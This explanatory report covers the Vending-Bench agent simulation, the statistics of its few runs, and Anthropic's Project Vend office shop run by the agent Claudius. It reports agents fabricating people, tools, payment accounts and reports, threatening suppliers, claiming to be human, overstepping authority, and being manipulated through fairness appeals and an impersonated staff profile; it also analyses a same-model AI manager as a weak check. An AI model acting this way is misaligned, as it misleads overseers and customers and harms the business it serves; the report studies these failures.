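The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one vending machine. The machine has 12 slots, half for small items and half for large ones. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end.

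Because the limit applies to messages, an agent that uses more messages per day gets through fewer simulated days. A run would end on day 100 at 20 messages a day and on day 200 at ten. OpenAI's o3-mini lasted longest among the stronger models, reaching day 222.

The agent can use email, search the web, check the storeroom inventory and bank balance, and use the memory tools described earlier. It cannot operate the vending machine directly, so it writes instructions to a sub-agent, a second AI agent that stands in for a human worker or a robot. The sub-agent can stock the machine, set prices, collect the cash and count the remaining items. The main agent can also ask the sub-agent what it did.

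To find stock, the agent searches the web for real wholesalers and emails them. The simulation looks up what the company sells, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, writes a realistic reply in the wholesaler's place. An order must include the product names, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number that the wholesaler can charge. The goods arrive in the storeroom a few days later, and the agent receives an email confirming the delivery.

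### One simulated day

On a rainy Saturday about a month into a run, for example, the morning message might list Friday's sales and a new email from a wholesaler confirming that 60 cans of cola should arrive on Monday. The agent might then check the storeroom, tell the sub-agent to move 15 bags of crisps into the machine and raise the price of cola to $2.20. Each tool call moves the clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or five hours, depending on the tool. When the agent has nothing left to do, it calls a tool that skips to the next day.

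The simulation calculates each product's daily sales separately. For cola, GPT-4o has supplied three numbers in advance: a reference price, the number of cans that would normally sell at that price, and the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. If these are $2, eight cans and −2, a price of $2.20 is 10% above the reference, so sales fall by 20%, to 6.4 cans. If Saturdays multiply sales by 1.5 and rain multiplies them by 0.75, sales on a rainy Saturday are 7.2 cans.

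Two more multipliers reflect the month and the variety of products. A good range raises sales, while too many options can cut them by up to half. The program then adds random noise, rounds the number and caps it at the number of cans in the machine.

The agent isn't given these numbers and has to infer them from its sales. A low price can look like success because it raises sales, even as it reduces profit. If a can costs $1, selling eight at the reference price of $2 brings a gross profit of $8. At $1.30, 35% lower, sales rise by 70% to 13.6 cans, but gross profit falls to about $4. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, made this kind of mistake, selling more items on average than the human participant but earning much less.

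### The scores

The models other than OpenAI's come from Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

| Participant | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 | 67 |
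| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 0 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 65 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 0 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 108 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 | 118 | 25 |

Five of the nine models ended with more than $500 on average, but six of the nine had at least one run in which they sold nothing. In the last row, Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and minimum are identical to the cent. That would take five runs with identical results, so the row probably describes a single run.

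In its highest-scoring run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine competently. It tracked each product's stock and average daily sales, identified the bestsellers, and worked out that more people bought drinks at weekends. Late in the run, when it was short of cash, it cut an order to 60 cans of Red Bull, citing sales of six or seven cans on an ordinary day and eight to ten at weekends. It followed much the same routine throughout, while o3-mini spent long periods just waiting for the next day.

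### How the runs broke down

Most of the failures began when an agent tried to restock the machine before its order had arrived. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told the sub-agent to restock, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. The storeroom was empty, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agents often treated this error as a crisis, whereas a person would probably have waited for the delivery email or looked again in the afternoon.

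Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. After failing to restock, the agent searched for a support team that did not exist. It had also misread the rules, and wrote as if the business would end after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It announced that the business had closed. When it was still charged the $2 fee, it addressed a report to the FBI about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". In later messages it declared the business dead and its assets surrendered to the FBI, and in one it said that the laws of physics made the business impossible.

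The model made the original mistake, but much of the strange text that followed came from a loop that it had no way to leave. Whenever the model replied without using a tool, the scaffold sent the same line: "Continue on your mission by using your tools." The agent had no tool for closing the business, so its refusals triggered more reminders, and the run continued for hundreds of messages.

The FBI report became the test's most famous episode. CBS News later described it as something that "Claudius", Anthropic's shop agent, did in a simulation before starting work in the company's offices. But the wording CBS quotes comes from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet run in the Vending-Bench paper. The disputed fees totaled $24, and no real shop lost money.

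Other models went wrong in their own ways after similar mistakes:

- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It sent daily threats whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.
- In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions in sentences, such as that it would now advance to the next day, without issuing the command in the required format. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. The habit may have fed itself, since each failed attempt joined the history from which the model produced the next one.
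- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.

A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, then produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It later began writing a story about an agent that reluctantly opens its inbox. While writing it, the model found that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, so it tried restocking again and made some sales.

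Some declines happened without a crisis. All the stronger models used their tools much less after about day 120. To see whether financial pressure mattered, Backlund and Petersson varied the daily fee and starting balance for GPT-4o mini. With a fee of $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the agent often just waited for the next day. A starting balance of $100 led to far fewer sales, while $2,500 led to only slightly more, but results varied too much between runs to draw a firm conclusion.

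### Was a full context window to blame?

Running out of memory does not seem to explain why the agents stopped selling. They saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, and language models often do worse as their input grows. Backlund and Petersson therefore compared the day each model's context window filled up with the day it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window was full after 51 days on average, but it kept selling until day 102. For o3-mini, the window was full after 52 days and sales continued until day 86. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its window was full.

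If longer input alone explained the decline, performance should have fallen as the input grew and stopped falling once it reached the limit. The models could also accept at least 100,000 tokens, far more than they received. In a further experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a window of 60,000 tokens of history than with one of 10,000.

The paper's weakest evidence is a correlation of only 0.167 between the two dates across the nine models, where 1 means they rise together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose row probably describes one run, the correlation is 0.81. Even 0.81 would not show that the context window is to blame, because an agent that uses few messages a day will reach both dates later, and nine averages cannot separate the two explanations.

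Backlund and Petersson conclude that the breakdowns are not directly related to the context window filling up, and suggest that memory limits are not to blame. The timing supports only the narrower claim that growing input was not the sole cause. Forgetting could still have contributed, because a full window keeps losing old messages. But it does not explain why an agent would mistake an expected delivery for a completed one when the email was only a few days old.

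### One person for five hours

The human baseline was one person, who did the task for five hours through a chat window with the same tools as the models. The participant knew nothing about the simulation beforehand. They negotiated prices, tried many kinds of products, searched for sales statistics and recorded suppliers' details. They did not discover that sales depended on the day of the week. After 67 simulated days they had sold 344 items and had a net worth of $844.05.

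Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, had higher average scores than this person, but the runs differed in length. The human gained $344 in 67 days, or $5.14 a day, and was still selling when time ran out. The average o3-mini run gained $407 and lasted at least 86 days, so it earned at most $4.73 a day and beat the human by running for longer. Sonnet's lead is more solid, since its average gain of $1,718 would come to $7.74 a day even if every run had lasted 222 days. However, much of that gain was unsold stock, and the human did about as well in cash.

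The paper also suggests that people would be more consistent than the models. Its evidence is that the participant, when asked, thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried. The suggestion is plausible because the task is so simple, but the evidence is one person's opinion of their own reliability.

One participant cannot represent people in general or people who run vending machines for a living. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Comparing AI with a larger group of people can give a different result. In *MerchantBench*,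 a later simulation of an online shop, the best AI set-up reached 27.3% of the human participants' average.

### What five runs can show

A model given the same instructions twice will usually behave differently, because it chooses its words partly at random, and one different email can change the months that follow. A mean should therefore be reported with a measure of spread, usually the sample standard deviation, *s*. Calculating it means subtracting the mean from each result, squaring the differences, adding them up, dividing by one less than the number of runs and taking the square root. The human did only one run, so *s* is undefined for the human because the calculation would divide by zero.

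The true mean is the average that a very large number of runs would approach. If the results follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, at least roughly, the 95% interval for the true mean is

mean ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of runs and *t* is a multiplier that grows as *n* shrinks. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true mean. A table from NIST (2015), the US standards agency, gives *t* as 2.78 for five runs. Dividing by √5 gives a margin of about 1.24*s* on either side. For three runs *t* is 4.30, and the margin is 2.48*s*.

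The more familiar multiplier, 1.96, would give only 0.88*s* for five runs. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works well for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such methods usually produce error bars that are much too small when data are scarce.

The Vending-Bench paper shows the spread only as shading on its graphs, but its other figures set a lower limit on *s* for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five runs add up to about $11,090. Only three increased their net worth, so the other two ended with $500 or less, and the worst had $476. The three successful runs must therefore have averaged at least $3,371. Even if all three were identical, *s* would be about $1,580 and the margin about $1,960, so the interval is at least as wide as about $260 to $4,180.

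The human's $844 is well inside that range. Five runs are too few to tell whether Sonnet's true average was far above that score or somewhat below it. The calculation is also rough because it assumes the results follow a bell curve, and Sonnet's split into two failures and three large successes.

Some later tests publish enough data to calculate the intervals properly. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran models five times each in a year-long simulation inspired by Vending-Bench. It reports mean profits and 95% intervals, which can be used to calculate *s*. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had each model manage 20 simulated machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It reports the standard deviation of final net assets over three runs, which can be used to calculate the interval.

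| Test and model | Runs | Mean | *s* | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AhaBench: GLM 5.1 | 5 | $2,884 | $361 | $2,436 to $3,332 |
| AhaBench: Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | $2,834 | $1,619 | $824 to $4,844 |
| AhaBench: Hy3 Preview | 5 | $1,555 | $713 | $670 to $2,441 |
| AutoVend: GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 309,350 yuan | 34,090 yuan | 225,000 to 394,000 yuan |
| AutoVend: GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 | 148,430 yuan | 16,700 yuan | 107,000 to 190,000 yuan |
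| AutoVend: Kimi K3 | 3 | 91,520 yuan | 41,750 yuan | −12,000 to 195,000 yuan |

GPT-6.1 Sol's interval is entirely above those of the other two AutoVend models in the table, so its lead is unlikely to be luck. Three runs each are too few to tell whether GLM-5.3-Flash is better than Kimi K3. Kimi K3's interval includes negative values, although all its runs ended with more than the starting 40,000 yuan, which shows how imprecise an estimate from three results is and how crude the normal approximation is for so few. All the AutoVend runs used the same simulated world and random seed, so the intervals do not account for how results might vary with different customers.

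Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. In AhaBench, the intervals for GLM 5.1 and Hy3 Preview overlap by $5, but comparing the models requires an interval for the difference between their means. That difference is $1,329, and its standard error is the square root of (361² + 713²)/5, or about $357. With a *t* of about 2.45, the margin is roughly $880, so the true difference is probably between $450 and $2,200, and GLM 5.1 very likely earned more.

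### Means, worst runs and bankruptcies

A model's average result in Vending-Bench can be unlike any of its individual runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572, a modest profit, but its typical run lost money. Four of its five runs failed within days without a sale and ended with between $476 and $500. The fifth must have ended with roughly $860 to $955 to produce that average. The mean would matter most to someone who owns hundreds of machines, because profits from the good machines can cover losses from the bad ones.

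The worst run gives some idea of how badly things could go for an owner with one machine and no savings, but agents with more runs have more chances of a disaster. The human ranked first in the "worst run" column partly because they had only one attempt, as Backlund and Petersson acknowledge. The column also makes agents that fail early look better. Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 because it stopped after about 18 days, before the daily fee could use up much of the money.

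For a lender, the share of runs that go bankrupt may matter more than either figure. Backlund and Petersson write that every model had runs that went bankrupt, but they don't say how many. An agent can run out of cash while it still owns unsold goods, so a run they call bankrupt can still end with a positive net worth. No run in the table ended with a net worth below $157.

A clearer example comes from AhaBench, where Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro made an average profit of $495 in the version of the simulation without refunds, phishing and other incidents. Two of its five runs went bankrupt, which in this test means losing $500, so the other three must have averaged a profit of nearly $1,160. Someone staking their only $500 would probably not accept those odds, though an investor with many such agents might.

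An agent could also stop operating without going bankrupt. Hy3 Preview had a mean profit of $1,555 in the version with incidents, but it completed the year in only one of its five runs. The simulator stopped the other four because the agent had gone 20 days without placing a successful order.

Five runs also give little information about rare failures. If a model goes bankrupt in 30% of all runs, the chance of seeing no bankruptcy in five runs is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Five runs without a bankruptcy therefore don't rule out a failure rate that would be unacceptable to a shop owner.

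### Why one lucky run misleads

Many tests of agents report a single attempt at each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated a well-known test of software repair ten times for each of six agents. The overall scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, even though each was an average over hundreds of tasks. Scores on a single long task can vary more because they lack this averaging. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one attempt at an expenses task and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

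A business simulation reduces months of decisions to one final number, so a company that chooses which run to report also chooses the result. If results are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Using the AhaBench figures, a company that publicised only its best of five runs could expect to show about $3,300 for GLM 5.1 and about $4,700 for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models earned almost the same on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 would appear far better at business because its results varied more.

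## Spring 2025: Claude runs a shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the trial Project Vend and nicknamed the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claudius. Andon Labs could run its earlier simulation five times under the same rules, but this trial happened only once because it took place in a real office with real customers. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to TIME, which saw the results before publication.

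In Vending-Bench, a formula determined how many cans customers bought. The customers in the office could also ask for new products, haggle and lie.

### Who did what

The shop was a small fridge with some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. In its instructions, Anthropic gave Claudius a name, an email address and a home office, and told it that it was a digital agent. Anthropic warned it not to order much more than would fit, about ten items per slot in the machine and 30 of each product in storage, and said it could go beyond the usual office snacks and drinks.

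Claudius could search the web, send emails, change the prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also keep notes outside its context window. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers.

People did nearly everything else. Andon Labs' staff came to the office to restock the fridge. According to Claudius's instructions, they charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions for free. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Claudius found suppliers online and wrote to them, but its email tool could not send real emails. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that people reviewed the emails before they went out, but by Anthropic's account none could have gone out. The trial therefore did not test whether Claudius could open an account with a real wholesaler,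 negotiate with one or follow up on a late delivery.

Claudius could not pay for goods by itself either. Anthropic wrote in its account of the second phase that it still withheld a payment interface so that the agent would always check with a person before buying anything.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, called the experiment one of the more striking demonstrations of "autonomous AI in the real world". Claudius made its own commercial decisions, but people supplied, carried and shelved everything it sold.

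### Where the money went

Claudius was good at finding products but much worse at charging for them. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch specialities. It also refused requests for dangerous or illegal goods, including methamphetamine.

One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. The customer may have been joking, but an $85 margin would have offset about two-fifths of the shop's loss.

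The most expensive mistake began when an employee asked, as another joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and other employees started asking for them too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. TIME reports that Claudius ordered around 40 and sold most of them at a loss. An average loss of $5 a cube would account for the shop's whole $200 loss, though other sales will also have affected the total.

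Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value and attributed the steepest drop to the purchase of these cubes. Buying stock does not reduce net worth if the stock is valued at cost, as it was in Vending-Bench. Either the chart valued the cubes at the lower prices Claudius was going to charge, or the drop came as it sold them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, the chart runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, and the value recovered briefly after that drop before falling sharply again.

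Discounts reduced the shop's takings on ordinary goods too. Employees talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and many other people then cited those discounts to get it to lower the prices it had quoted them. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that appeals to fairness often worked, such as when a customer complained that a colleague had a code and they did not. Claudius also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

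Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who, as one of them pointed out, made up 99% of its customers. The discount therefore cut the price for almost everyone. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $2.40, the discount lowers the price to $1.80, and the shop loses 20 cents on every can. Claudius called the employee's objection an excellent point. After more discussion it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

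Claudius also made errors that nobody had persuaded it to make. For a time it told customers to send payments to a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of strong sales only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for Sumo Citrus, a type of mandarin.

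Anthropic's employees were unusual customers who tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. When Willison first read about the trial, he wondered whether anyone could have trusted them not to. Andon Labs later ran machines at several companies and reports that users usually tried to trick each one several times a day. It accepted some loss of realism because these attempts amounted to free safety testing.

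In an ordinary office, Claudius would probably have faced fewer demands for free tungsten, but it would also have had less help. An employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, which Claudius turned into a "Custom Concierge" service, and customers pointed out the problems with its discounts and its Coke Zero price. The invented Venmo account, the failure to look up costs and the missed Irn-Bru sale were Claudius's own mistakes, regardless of the customers' intentions.

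The shop may also have lost more than $200. Neither Anthropic nor TIME reports how many hours Andon Labs worked, whether the net worth figure includes its fee, or what the model cost to run. For example, if the books left out ten hours of restocking at $20 an hour, the true loss would be $400.

### The episode of 31 March and 1 April

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but there was no such person. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". In messages overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

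The next morning Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders itself. It wrote to one employee that it was at the vending machine, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, and would be there until 10:30. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius responded by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius eventually noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security, where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke to believe it was a person. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened. Claudius gave the puzzled employees the April Fool's explanation, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

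Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius got out of it. It does mention that the set-up was somewhat deceptive and that Claudius had discovered parts of the deception. For example, the experimenters had told Claudius it was using email when it was using Slack. Discovering this might make an agent's messages more suspicious, but it does not seem enough to explain why Claudius claimed it could wear a blazer.

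Marks, Lindsey and Olah give a partial explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). A language model first learns to predict text, and in doing so learns to imitate the many characters who appear in it. Further training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant. Marks and his colleagues argue that the model still draws on the other characters when it writes the assistant's words. Many of those characters are human, so the model sometimes writes as if the assistant were human too. They cite the blazer message and a case in which OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook.

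This helps explain what the messages said. In most of the text a model learns from, someone who owns a shop, has a home office and promises a delivery is a person. Claudius's instructions gave it the shop and the home office, though they also said it was a digital agent. This doesn't explain the timing, since the instructions had been much the same for weeks. Perhaps one invention led to the next, because the conversation with Sarah became part of the history the model was continuing, much as o3-mini's malformed commands in Vending-Bench may have led to more of them. Nobody has tested this by rerunning the same weeks without the conversation with Sarah.

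The episode seems to have done little commercial harm. Claudius could not have carried out its threat to use another restocking service, because it could not email outside companies. A business with a real supplier could have lost that supplier over an argument about a person who did not exist. Anthropic is more worried that many businesses might one day depend on agents built on similar models, which could fail at the same time for similar reasons.

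### Fixable or unfit

Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius" to run an office vending business, but it also said the shop had come close to success and argued that most of the errors were probably easy to fix. It proposed firmer instructions, better search, software to track customers, and regular prompts for the agent to reflect on how the business was doing. It suspected that Claudius gave in so readily because Anthropic had trained the underlying model to be a helpful assistant. In the longer term, developers could train a model for business by rewarding sound decisions, and newer models would be more capable and better at handling long histories. Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", since in some cases they would only need to match human performance at a lower cost.

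Al-Sibai, in *Anthropic Let an AI Agent Run a Small Shop*, rejected the idea that Claudius had been close to success and wrote that everything about the project seemed to show how bad AI is at managing things in the real world. PC Gamer's *Anthropic tasked an AI with running a vending machine in its offices* quoted the line "Never send a human to do a machine's job" from *The Matrix* and thought the shop showed that the line was backwards.

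The accounts give Anthropic some support. The shop was down $200 after five weeks, and a few better decisions, such as looking up the price of tungsten, could have let it break even. The critics were also generalising from one run of one model. But a shop can come close to breaking even under an incompetent manager. Claudius already knew who its customers were when it went back to discounts, and it already knew about the free Coke Zero, so better search would not have prevented either mistake. No person ran the same shop for comparison, so the trial cannot show how far below human performance Claudius fell, though few shopkeepers would probably invent their own payment details as it did.

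Early evidence supported the critics' view that a newer model would not be enough by itself to stop agents from being too eager to please. By late August 2025, Andon Labs had tried six models across its seven office machines. It reported that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular intervention by its staff, and that they still routinely put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It cancelled orders from that promotion only after someone questioned the finances and it asked Andon Labs for guidance.

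Project Vend's second phase, in which the shop began to make money, could test several of Anthropic's predictions. If Claudius had sold below cost because it lacked information, showing it what it had paid for each item should have reduced those sales. If it had quoted bad prices because it answered too quickly, instructions to research each request first should have helped. Firmer instructions should also have led Claudius to give fewer discounts, but this was harder to judge because employees were getting tired of asking.

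Separating the effect of the newer models from that of the tools was even harder. Anthropic kept changing the models, instructions and software, with no clear boundary between the phases, so a rise in profit could have come from any of them. The absence of another blazer episode didn't prove much either, since the first had happened only once and for unknown reasons.

Two predictions remained untested. One was that rewarding a model for good business decisions during training would remove its tendency to please people. Anthropic did not train a model specifically to run a shop, so the second phase could not test this. The other was that an AI manager could match a person at a lower cost. Testing that would have required a human manager for comparison and a full account of what Andon Labs' labour and the model cost.

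## Late 2025: AI managers and specialist agents join the shop

In the second half of 2025, Project Vend grew from one agent with a small fridge into a team of agents selling goods in San Francisco, New York and London. It also began to make money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results with heavy losses in April and May and steady profits from October. Anthropic published the chart but does not explain whether these profits account for Andon Labs' labour or the cost of running the models.

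### New tools and compulsory checks

Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic revised the agent's instructions but added no new defences against manipulation. Andon Labs also split Claudius into parallel branches, its founders told Latent Space, because a single agent might have to jump between ten open Slack conversations. Each branch followed one conversation and shared some memory with the others, and Claudius still seemed to customers like one shopkeeper.

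New software gave Claudius records of its customers, suppliers and orders, and its stock list now always showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius could use a web browser to compare prices and delivery times, set itself reminders, and create payment links so that customers paid before it ordered anything.

Anthropic found it especially useful to make Claudius follow a procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. If it instead guessed that a speaker cost $30 and quoted $36, and the real cost with delivery was $48, the shop would lose $12. With the procedure, Claudius's quotes became more realistic, with higher prices and longer waits. Anthropic compares such checklists to bureaucracy, which helps employees avoid mistakes that others have already made.

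### The chain of command

Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, set targets for Claudius, the agent that sold food and drink. The targets included selling 100 items in a week and making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the agents. When a customer wanted a special deal, Claudius could ask Cash for permission. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom merchandise. The people running the project could overrule all three agents.

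Andon Labs added an agent called Cash to curb Claudius's generosity and told it to always put profit first. In one message, Cash praised Claudius for a day's revenue of $408.75, banned prices with a margin below 50% and ended with "Build the empire." It also wrote that the shop was $12,287.25 short of its $15,000 quarterly target, although its reported total so far of $2,649.20 would leave a gap of $12,350.80.

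Claudius was easily confused about who was in charge. It organised a vote on the new chief executive's name, and one participant convinced it that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, which then received 164,000 votes. Claudius later confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The project's overseers had to give the position back to Cash.

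### What the manager changed

Anthropic reports these changes after Cash's arrival:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Cash also refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of all such requests.

A refund can cost a shop more than a discount. On a $10 item, a 20% discount gives up $2 and a full refund gives up $10. A shop that cut these discounts from 100 a month to 20 would save $160, but it would lose an extra $200 if its refunds rose from 10 to 30. Anthropic did not publish the sums involved, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the real shop. The company suspects that the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

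Some of the changes may have had other causes. A shop that sells more will usually issue more refunds even if its policy stays the same, and many of the employees who used to press for discounts had lost interest.

The two agents also wasted time together. Some mornings the staff found that Cash and Claudius had been messaging each other all night in increasingly religious language. In one exchange, they celebrated "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" after 12 hours and 47 minutes. Andon Labs later grouped the agents' messages by meaning and found a cluster of religious and existential ones. Every message added to the cost of running the models. Anthropic eventually solved the problem with firmer instructions.

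### Why a copy makes a weak supervisor

Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many weaknesses. Shared weaknesses make a manager less useful as a check. Suppose a shop agent misses one bad deal in five. If its manager also misses one in five, but their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of all bad deals get through. If the manager misses four-fifths of the bad deals that the agent missed, 16% get through. If it misses all of them, 20% get through, the same as with no manager.

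The manager also depended on its subordinate for information. The founders said on Latent Space that Cash would start out strict, Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation, and Cash would agree to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agreed on whatever they were discussing. Petersson guesses that both fell back into being helpful assistants once their own messages had filled the context window.

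Mandatory price checks avoided this problem by bringing in prices from suppliers' websites, which neither agent had produced and which a customer's sympathetic story could not change.

Anthropic considers Clothius a more successful addition than Cash, partly because its role was clearly separate. Clothius had its own products and design tools, which left Claudius free to concentrate on snacks. Stress balls, its most popular custom product, sold at a margin of over 40%, according to The Decoder, although hats with the shop's own brand lost about 50%. Clothius even made a profit on some kinds of tungsten cube. But custom merchandise may simply be a better business than canned drinks, and Anthropic does not compare Clothius's results with what Claudius would have earned with the same products and tools.

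### The work people still did

Anthropic concedes that the three agents needed "a great deal of human support":

- A person still checked every purchase.
- People delivered the goods and stocked the shelves in all three cities.
- Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave logos on the tungsten cubes itself, which made it much easier to sell them at a profit.
- Two people gave sales advice.
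- Employees stepped in when the agents were about to make bad or illegal deals.

In one such case, an engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Instead of delivering onions, the shop would pay the engineer the difference if the market price was higher, and the engineer would pay the shop if it was lower. At 80 cents, the top of the range Cash had found, the shop would have owed $60. Another employee pointed out that a US law from 1958, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

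When someone reported thefts from its fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down when another employee told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

### Incidents at seven office machines

People also had to intervene at shops other than Anthropic's. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes incidents at its seven office machines, which had more than 500 users. The agent that sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 did so during a "Happy Hour" in which it offered everything for $1, including special orders. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It estimated that it had taken $40 in revenue for goods that would cost about $493,000 to supply.

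Human checks stopped two other schemes. A customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked an agent for new language-processing algorithms. The agent tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license some, but a human reviewer blocked the message. The agent could see only people's names on Slack, so other customers copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and convinced it to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody placed the order, because a person still had to complete each purchase.

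Some agents invented colleagues and tools. One running on OpenAI's GPT-5 told Andon Labs that it filled Amazon shopping baskets with a script. No such script existed, but when challenged, the agent gave its name and a list of its inputs. Another agent, running on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team. Its written reasoning included a reminder not to make up real names, immediately followed by names for all four members. It also summarised a safety inspection for which no report existed. Andon Labs found that in nearly all the deception it saw, an agent fabricated something to satisfy a request.

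At one site, two agents handled daily operations under a chief executive agent. In months of working together, they never tried to overrule or bypass it, but the chief executive agent did not always act sensibly. Once, when customers were waiting for refunds that Andon Labs' staff processed by hand and the staff did not reply for a while, it created many useless notes and tasks about an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE".

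Andon Labs noticed that agents used more extreme language with each other than with customers, and that this language escalated over time. A reminder of the profit goal from a staff member or a friendly customer could help an agent get back to its job. Like the price check, these reminders came from outside the agents' conversation.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees were so used to Claudius that they had mostly stopped testing it, so the company lent a machine to *The Wall Street Journal*. Reporters there could try both the original one-agent set-up and the new one with a manager. The technology columnist Joanna Stern led the trial, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025).

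Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius began with $1,000. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 per order without approval. Early on, it told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions".

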